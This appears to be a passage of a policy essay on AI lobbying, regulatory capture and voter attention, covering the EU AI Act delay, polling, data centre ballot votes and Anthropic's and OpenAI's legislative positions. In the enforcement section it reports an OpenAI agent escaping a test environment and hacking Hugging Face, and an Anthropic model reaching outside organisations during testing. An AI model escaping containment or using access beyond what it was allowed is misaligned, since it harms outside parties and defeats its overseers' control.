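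Germany's own industrial aims fit the result better. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives in April 2026 that he would push to ease EU rules on AI and exempt industry where possible, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Machine building is one of Germany's largest industries, so Merz had reasons to help it whether or not its association lobbied him. He was also speaking to the people who wanted the exemption. In a case like this, lobbyists point out which clause to change, and a friendly government uses its power to change it.

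The machinery exemption is the strongest candidate for capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The original Act provides a standard for the public interest, the text moved away from it, and the industry asked for that exact change. It is harder to show that the industry's request caused the change, because Germany's government also wanted it. An elected parliament also approved the exemption in public, and the public may lose nothing if the Commission writes strong machinery rules. The delay is a weaker case because late standards could have caused much of it.

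Frontier developers gained little. Their duties took effect on time, and the Omnibus gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The office alone now supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises in the EU, order access to a system, and impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs it. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two negotiators, said the aim was to preserve the Act's architecture. The other, Arba Kokalari, told entrepreneurs, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

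### The contest over enforcement

Opponents of the AI Act kept fighting it after it passed, turning to the dates its rules would take effect, the standards and the list of products it covers, which few voters follow. The EU postponed the high-risk rules less than two years after the Act came into force, before most of them had applied. That is a warning for the plan in *A Narrow Path*, which depends on its controls lasting 20 years.

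Enforcement against frontier developers has only just begun. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and demanded more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), but it has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

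Political pressure can affect the steps between an investigation and a fine. LobbyControl reports that in March 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine against Google under a different digital law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The AI Office also needs enough technical staff. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is to provide them, but subject to the EU's ordinary budget process.

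OpenAI and Anthropic may also have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish the companies for them. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If that argument fails, the EU will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer puts it on the market, which may be too late for the disasters that transition plans are meant to prevent. Lawmakers would have to reopen the Act to close this gap, which would give companies another chance to weaken it. Meta has already told the Irish government that it wants a complete overhaul of Europe's digital rules and that the Omnibus "falls significantly short".

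## When does public concern defeat lobbying?

Business usually gets its way on policies that few voters follow, and much less reliably on those that many voters care about. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper built a theory on this difference. If it holds for AI, whether governments restrain the technology depends less on how many people favour restraint than on how many would vote against a politician who blocks it. Polls in 2026 found large majorities for regulating or slowing AI, but few people who put AI at the top of their concerns.

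### Why business wins when few people watch

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) covers the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, and layoffs often follow. Despite these high stakes, Culpepper found that the public rarely pays attention to the rules, so parties and legislatures mostly leave them to organised managers. *Quiet politics* (2011), an essay on the book, reports that business elites generally got the system they preferred.

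Culpepper credits this success to managers' superior lobbying and to legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. Culpepper (2021) adds in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that business benefits from its expertise, its place in elite networks and associations that present a united position. For example, when a government hands a technical question to a committee of experts, companies often appoint or employ many of the members, and hardly anyone objects when the subject is obscure.

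These advantages shrink when voters start following an issue. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". A politician who defers to industry on a subject in the news risks looking bought, and a rival can win votes by taking the other side.

Public attention gives opponents of business lobbying only a chance of winning, though. Swiss business lost popular votes on executive pay and immigration, but its associations helped defeat an inheritance tax by saying it would kill small and medium-sized companies.

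In Culpepper's account, voters influence governments only when governments think voters are watching. In April 2026, few senior congressional staff thought voters were watching AI. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November, 6% named AI or data centres and 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

### What unity and money can achieve

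Companies are not necessarily strongest when they all agree. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. According to American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless it had public opinion on its side. Voters often follow the issues that unite business, which gives politicians an electoral reason to resist.

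Smith's finding matters for a halt to frontier training, which the industry would probably unite to oppose. A halt would also be front-page news, so public opinion would matter more than it does for a disclosure rule. Advocates of a halt would then need firm support from most voters.

Having more money is also a weaker advantage than it seems. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying Washington from 1999 to 2002, and interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials. The side with more money won only about half the time. Most coalitions included both rich and poor groups, so the sides were more evenly matched than their members' individual budgets would suggest. The status quo was a better guide to the outcome, because policy had not changed after four years on about six in ten issues.

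Money still has some influence. Existing policy partly reflects what rich groups won earlier, and a group that defends it only has to prevent change. In AI policy, this inertia helps developers who oppose a federal licensing requirement, but it also helps defenders of state laws who oppose a federal override.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic about the public's influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income Americans and of people richer than 90% of the population, and with the positions of powerful interest groups. Middle-income Americans' views had almost no effect once the study accounted for those of the rich and the interest groups. Even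 when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

Critics mostly dispute what these results show about the rich and the middle class, whose views are hard to separate statistically. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the method tends to underestimate average citizens' influence by a wide margin. Peter Enns (2015) argued that policy would often look much the same whichever group politicians followed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that the rich got their way on only 53% of the rest. These objections mostly do not address Gilens and Page's other finding, that organised interests have substantial influence of their own.

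Gilens and Page measured public support for policies but not their salience, so they did not test Culpepper's theory directly. But pollsters seldom ask about subjects nobody has heard of, so most of the 1,779 questions probably concerned policies that had received some public attention. Evidently, some attention is often not enough for a majority to get the policy it wants.

### Broad support, low priority

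Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held this view in a September AP-NORC poll, including 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center put the share at 63% in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Opinion seems to have barely changed over a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, although the two polls offered different answer choices.

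Support for regulation is just as broad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of respondents, including majorities of both parties, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

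Voters seem less persuaded than officials by the argument about competition with China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

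Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Offered only a temporary ban or no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. But when the choice was between required safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. If Congress seriously considered a halt, developers could offer to accept standards instead, and most voters would probably prefer that.

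Far fewer people treat AI as a priority, and the number depends on how pollsters ask. In July, Puck (2026) asked voters to choose the two most important issues facing the country. In October, AP-NORC asked adults which issues were among the most important to their vote, and Gallup asked registered voters how important each issue was. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped Gallup's list.

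| Poll | What people could answer | Result for AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, July 2026 | First and second choice | 4% (2% as first choice) | Cost of living, 45% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Several issues | 35% | The economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October 2026 | A rating for each issue | 30% called data centre construction extremely important | Iran, 47% |

The 4% and the 35% are compatible, because someone who may choose only two issues has to leave out AI if prices and corruption worry them more. Puck's question is therefore the better guide to what decides a vote, while AP-NORC's is better for estimating how many people have AI in mind at all. Concern may have grown between July and October, but the questions differ too much to tell.

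A politician can safely ignore a large majority on an issue if few of its members will change their vote over it. Suppose 70,000 voters in a district support a safety bill and 30,000 oppose it, but only 2% on each side would change their vote over it. A representative who opposes the bill loses 1,400 votes and gains 600, for a net loss of 800. If industry advertising on other subjects can move 2,000 votes, opposing the bill is the safer choice. If 10% on each side would change their vote, the net loss grows to 4,000, and the representative does better by supporting the bill.

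Voters who care about AI may not know which party to reward. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

That month, alarm about AI rose in Washington, but Congress passed no law. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how members of both parties then pressed for AI bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, asked for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems. But the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, 15 days before he signed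 the White House accord with six companies. A few party leaders can hold up a bill until attention moves elsewhere, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Do data centre votes help frontier restraint?

The data centre votes of November 2026 are the clearest defeat that voters have inflicted on the AI industry. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and they voted against the data centres in 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

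Lobbyists have few openings in such a vote, because voters decide directly, without a committee or friendly official in between. The score probably overstates opponents' chances in a typical town, since they have most reason to seek a ballot measure where they expect to win. Still, Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed (Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

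Most of the complaints were local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had fought for years. Olson's argument helps explain why these campaigns succeed. The residents near a proposed site are few, have a lot to lose and can easily meet, unlike the people at risk from a future frontier model.

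People who oppose a nearby data centre also don't necessarily support restraining AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules. Another 27% favoured a pause, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home. So at least a quarter of these supporters wanted development to continue but wouldn't support a data centre nearby.

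Companies can address many of the local complaints without accepting limits on their models. They can pay for new power plants, reduce pollution or build somewhere else. In the post where he called AI takeover a hoax, Trump also complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

The campaigns against data centres may still help frontier restraint. Developers need computing power to train larger models, so enough local refusals could slow them down. Politicians have also seen that candidates can oppose the industry's plans and win. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas after calling for an end to a data centre tax break projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who had demanded a temporary halt to data centres, was elected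 governor. Neither proposal would limit which models developers can train, but politicians like these may be more willing than their predecessors to vote for a frontier safety bill.

### Comparing six contests

Culpepper's theory predicts that industry will win the contests few voters followed and lose more often when many did. The ratings of voter attention below are rough judgements, because no pollster asked the same question before each decision.

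| Contest | Voter attention | Who decided | Outcome | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, September 2024 | Low | California's governor | Veto | Yes |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Probably low | US Senate, in a public vote | Industry's allies lost 99–1 | No |
| EU delay, 2026 | Low | European Parliament and national governments | Later and narrower high-risk rules; frontier duties kept | Partly |
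| White House accord, September 2026 | Rising | The president and six companies | Public promises without penalties | Partly |
| Races for Congress, November 2026 | Moderate | Voters | Industry's largest general-election bet lost, in a good year for Democrats | Unclear |
| Data centre measures, November 2026 | High in the towns concerned | Voters | Data centres lost 40 of 41 | Yes |

SB 1047 fits Culpepper's finding because few Californians seem to have had a firm view of the bill. The moratorium's defeat is harder to explain that way, since few voters followed it and the industry's allies still lost badly. They lost because child safety advocates, state officials and some conservatives were already organised against the moratorium. Its supporters also needed to change the status quo, so Baumgartner and colleagues' finding explains this defeat better than Culpepper's does.

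The EU machinery exemption looks like a typical case of quiet politics, since a trade association won a technical change that few voters would have noticed. But the duties on frontier developers survived even though they were just as obscure to most voters. One possible reason is that they fall mainly on American companies, which European politicians have less incentive to protect.

The accord fits only in part, because voters had no say in its terms, even if their worries helped bring it about. We learn least from the races for Congress, because party explains most of the results.

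Six contests are far too few to test the theory. Only three give a clear answer, and the theory is right about two of them. Random guessing would do at least that well half the time. Three of the six contests also took place in the same country within five weeks, so those three aren't independent. Anyone who rates voter attention now already knows who won, which could bias the ratings. Researchers could run a fairer test by measuring attention to dozens of state AI bills before legislators vote on them.

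### When attention moves on

Even if public concern defeats lobbying, it may not last long enough to protect the result. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. As people learn what they would have to give up to solve the problem, they lose interest and turn to another one.

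Downs expected this cycle when a problem hurts only a minority, when its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and when the subject stops being exciting. Catastrophic risk from frontier models meets the first two conditions for now, because no catastrophe has happened and many people find AI useful. It may not meet the third, because new models and incidents keep AI in the news. People who blame data centres for their electricity costs are reminded of the problem with every bill, so anger about data centres could outlast fear of frontier models.

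Downs also noted that the agencies and programmes people create during a burst of concern often outlast it. A short period of alarm can therefore have lasting effects if legislators have a bill ready. But officials still have to choose the tests, approve exemptions and decide whom to fine. These are technical questions on which companies have the most expertise, and voters are unlikely to follow them. In Illinois, for example, the first audits of frontier developers are due in 2028, and public concern may have faded by then.

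In a later article, Culpepper argues that angry voters can't be expected to end private bargaining, because populist parties in power make private deals with business as readily as other parties do. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary heavily taxed foreign banks, which were unpopular after the financial crisis, but let German carmakers keep their favourable arrangements because Hungary's growth depended on them. An American government under similar pressure could punish one unpopular AI developer and leave the others free to build what they like.

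## Is lobbying for regulation also a form of capture?

Asking for regulation can be a form of capture if the rule a company wants serves the company at the public's expense. Several frontier developers have called for AI rules, and some investors say these developers are trying to shut out smaller competitors. The evidence for that is weak, because most of these rules exempt small developers. A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 supports the separate worry that a developer may ask for rules under which the government would struggle to stop it.

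### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the late 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations, looking for ones that cost too much. To his surprise, the companies that had to pay for them did not always object, and some were afraid he would get rid of them.

Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Yandle thought such coalitions did best when the public was already worried about a problem and the proposed solution moved money to an organised group.

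The theory allows for the Baptists to be right and the law to be good. Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers profit from it. The moral argument can also favour looser rules, as with Nvidia's national-security case for selling chips to China. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, found the pattern under every administration, but the arguments that worked varied greatly between them.

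### When a rule costs rivals more

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The competitors must then raise their prices or leave the market, so the company can charge more or take over their customers.

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year, whatever its size.

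| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost if developers under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% of revenue | Nothing |
| $501 million | 4% of revenue | 4% of revenue |
| $50 billion | 0.04% of revenue | 0.04% of revenue |

Without the exemption, the smallest developer would probably have to close or sell itself. If ten developers of that size closed, and the largest one took over a fifth of their combined $500 million in sales at a 40% profit margin, it would gain $40 million, twice what the law cost it. The exemption removes that gain.

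The exemption still leaves the largest developers with some advantage. A developer that has just crossed the threshold pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest developer does, and it may be a more serious competitor than a tiny start-up.

Thresholds can also cover more companies over time. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover many ordinary models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the largest companies instead of particular models. SB 53's revenue test already partly takes this approach, because it spares small firms however cheap computing becomes.

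### The accusation against Anthropic

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI. In his account, the Baptists were people who feared the technology, and the bootleggers were chief executives who hoped to become a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and wrote that it was mainly responsible for a wave of state rules that hurt start-ups.

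There is a serious case that lobbying for regulation can also be a form of capture. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so public fear of AI may help its business. A commentary from Fudan University describes Anthropic's proposals as partly a tool for building credibility and strengthening its market position. A law based on Anthropic's existing practices would cost it little and force competitors to adopt them. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

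Anthropic now also wants the whole industry to slow down. Amodei called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public.

Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller developers. In the September essay he acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture and said the company had tried to put "prudence over profit".

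The exemptions are the best evidence for his side. California, New York and Illinois apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes a similar threshold but would also cover companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This would include well-funded newcomers, which are the most likely to challenge Anthropic but also the most able to build a dangerous model. A $20 million compliance cost would be at most 2% of what such a company spends on research.

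The opposition to SB 1047 also counts against Sacks's argument. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although they could pay for compliance more easily than any start-up could. If they had expected it to protect them from competition, they would have had a reason to support it.

High costs already keep most companies away from the frontier. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several, because training is very expensive and each extra use costs little. A $20 million duty adds little to this barrier. But Vipra and Korinek also warn that leading developers might lobby to deter new competitors, and that a concentrated market may lead to more regulatory capture.

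The venture capital firms that make this accusation own shares in the start-ups they say regulation would harm, and Andreessen's firm is one of the main funders of the campaign for lighter rules. They may still be right, but because both sides have an interest in the outcome, motive alone is not enough to decide which to believe.

### Using safety to avoid oversight

Other critics make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies use safety work to keep government oversight weak. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge describe two ways this can happen. A company can adopt a protective technology that moves its activities outside an existing law. For instance, it may train on software-generated (synthetic) data and argue that privacy rules no longer apply. It can also promote its own evaluations and alignment methods until officials rely on voluntary standards that the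 industry controls.

The White House accord of September 2026 shows how the second route could work. The companies' promises may well make AI safer, but they also give officials a reason to think that binding rules are unnecessary.

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) raises the related problem that safety regulation can fall under the industry's influence. A developer could ask for a law strict enough to calm the public and replace stronger state laws, but too weak to stop the developer from releasing a model. Such a law could benefit the developer without harming any start-ups.

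### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI has moved from asking for licences to opposing them, and then part of the way back.

- **2023:** Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take licences away. Days later, he and two colleagues wrote that less capable models should not face licences or audits. Meanwhile OpenAI was lobbying to narrow the EU's rules.
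- **2024:** OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required no licence.
- **2025:** In March it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".
- **2026:** OpenAI supported the Illinois law with mandatory audits. In June it published its blueprint for a federal law that would override state rules. In September, Altman responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace, as Karpf notes.

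The blueprint contains requirements beyond those OpenAI was willing to accept in 2025, including evaluations of severe risks, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. But the Institute for Security and Technology found that these requirements depend on testing methods and other groundwork that do not yet exist. If Congress barred state rules immediately but the federal tests took three years to create, developers would face less oversight in the meantime.

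Self-interest explains some of this history. OpenAI was the clear market leader when it asked for licences in 2023, according to Vipra and Korinek, and Anthropic was ahead when it asked for a slowdown in 2026. But Anthropic also supported regulation when it was far behind, and in September Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed their competitor Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown. Political conditions changed too. By 2025 Trump opposed new AI rules, so asking for licences would have gained OpenAI little, and by the autumn of 2026 voters and Congress were much more worried about AI.

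### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The 37-page text was unfinished, with penalties and time limits left blank or in brackets (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026).

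Parts of the draft were stricter than existing state law. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and required outside evaluations every 180 days. Hashim was very critical of the draft but thought its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act.

The dispute was mostly about who could stop a dangerous model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

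The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, initially for 45 days. The judge would not defer to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

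The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence. A developer could choose and pay its evaluator, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The restriction on fees would not prevent this, because a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

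Under the draft, states would lose their power to set rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim reports that it was also written to keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

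Some of this conflicts with Anthropic's earlier statements. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as technology changes. In its June framework, it asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, and said Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework. By that measure, the draft was too weak to justify overriding state laws.

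Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices as a starting point and would rewrite the section on state laws to leave states a larger role. He added that some members of Congress would support a bill only if it put some constraints on regulation. He defended court approval as a protection against abuse, compared it to emergency powers over workplace safety, and noted that the harm thresholds came from California law.

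The fear of abuse is reasonable, since the administration had already halted one of Anthropic's models after months of conflict with the company. But Mowshowitz would guard against abuse another way, by letting the government block a model first and having a court review the order quickly afterwards. He points out that under the workplace safety law Cimino cited, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. If a model might escape control within days, waiting for a court before blocking it could keep the government from acting in time.

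Cimino's point about Congress better explains why there is some limit on state laws than why the federal law is so weak. The July FRONTIER Act had a similar override and a Republican sponsor, but it let the commerce secretary suspend a model directly. Merchant, a critic of the whole industry, drew a broader conclusion in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026) and accused Anthropic of trying to write its own laws.

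The draft bill does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because no member of Congress had introduced it and it changed no policy. It does show a developer asking for regulation while trying to limit the government's power over the company. The bill's main fault was that it would have made strong restraint harder, although Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation.

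### Telling public spirit from self-interest

Outsiders can check whether a company supports rules that would burden it, even though they cannot know its executives' motives. The table applies five tests to Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it support duties beyond its existing practice? | Not with SB 53; yes in its 2026 proposals | Yes in 2023; no in 2025; partly in 2026 |
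| Does it spare small competitors? | Yes | Yes, in its 2023 proposal |
| Do its private requests match its public ones? | No: its draft bill was weaker than its framework | No: it lobbied to narrow European rules while calling for licences |
| Could regulators or states tighten the rules later? | Yes in its 2025 statement; mostly no in its draft | States could not under its 2026 blueprint |
| Did it back a strict bill that could have passed? | It saw benefits in SB 1047 after winning cuts, but did not endorse it | It opposed SB 1047 |

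Anthropic does somewhat better, mainly because it has supported regulation more consistently. Neither company has yet fully backed a bill that could stop it from releasing a profitable model. Support for modest laws is weak evidence that a company would accept such a limit, because those are the laws that pass anyway, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found when it compared state bills up to June 2026.

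Amodei has since gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, he proposed legislation that would require testing, audits and evaluators working inside companies. It would also limit the speed of AI development and prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic, though in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

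Whether a speed limit on AI development would hurt Anthropic depends on its design. If a rule halved every developer's rate of progress, a competitor six months behind would need a year to reach the leader's present level, so the leader would keep its advantage for longer. If the rule instead stopped everyone at a fixed level of capability, competitors could catch up while the leader waited. The leader's support for a cap like that would be hard to explain as an attempt to protect its lead.

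## What have AI safety advocates achieved against industry money?

AI safety advocates have helped defeat attempts to override state AI laws, and sponsors of federal bills have adopted some of their demands. But the advocates have not yet won a federal law that binds a frontier developer. Lack of campaign money no longer explains this, because they outspent the industry's side in the 2026 congressional races, partly with donations from people who work in the industry.

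### Who the advocates are

These groups all want governments to restrain AI, but they differ widely on how much.

| Group | What it asks for | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Transparency from developers, chip export controls, rules on AI-enabled bioweapons and cyberattacks | Issue advertising, and three allied super PACs (Republican, Democratic and bipartisan) |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Mandatory testing and government-set standards that states may exceed | Lobbying, advertising in lawmakers' home states, joint letters |
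| Encode | Safety duties for frontier developers | Sponsoring state bills, negotiating over federal ones |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Laws against catastrophic risks | Sponsoring and lobbying for bills |
| Guardrails Alliance | Regulation, and politicians who refuse AI industry money | Campaigning against candidates the industry supports |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence, and licensing | Briefing lawmakers one by one and asking them to take a public position |
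| PauseAI | An international halt to training the most capable models | Volunteer protests and letters to lawmakers |

Some of the groups share leaders. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Public First Action is a nonprofit that may campaign in elections as long as that is not its main activity. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at super PAC attacks on candidates who favour regulation.

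Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The second gift took the group's total above $100 million, so Anthropic has supplied at most 40% of it. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, Carson says that employees of OpenAI, Google and X have also donated. Outsiders can't check this because the group does not disclose its donors.

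Anthropic's donations to Public First Action come with the condition that they not be used to influence the election of any candidate. Many journalists had assumed that the first gift would pay for campaign advertisements, and neither Anthropic nor the group corrected them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed the condition only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action, since politicians may have thought it had far more to spend on defending them than it did.

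The condition is weaker than it sounds. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on this type of nonprofit as requiring it to spend less than half its money on campaigning. If Public First Action spends $40 million of Anthropic's money on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Education can also closely resemble campaigning. One of the group's advertisements said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It may not count as political activity because it didn't tell viewers how to vote.

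Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

### Who has more money?

AI safety advocates have outspent the industry in elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring regulation spent $44.4 million, about $1.60 for every dollar spent by industry-aligned super PACs, which spent $27.9 million. The industry's side had raised more but left more than $20 million unspent.

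At the rate Issue One found for early 2026, large technology companies and their associations spend as much on federal lobbying in a year as Public First Action had raised in total by June. The lobbying figure covers all subjects, not only AI.

The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic's money counts as industry money. Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic among the industry donors who gave money "to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies". That description doesn't fit Anthropic's $40 million because of the condition attached to it, but Anthropic is plainly part of the industry.

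Olson's theory predicts that the millions of people who would benefit from restraint will not pay to get it, and mostly they haven't. A few rich donors, tech workers and one developer have paid instead. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to Anthropic executives, has funded safety groups for years. A newer donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he got involved because politicians might stay silent if they feared a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless" opponent. Carson promises that no official who backs safeguards will "stand alone". Such money could weaken the industry's threat against whoever sponsors a strict bill first, though it did not get Alex Bores elected.

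### Can one developer capture its own critics?

A movement that depends on one developer for funding may adopt that developer's goals. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, it listed the group's priorities. All of them suited Anthropic, and none would stop it from training a larger model. Transparency rules would formalise much of what the company already did, and export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors.

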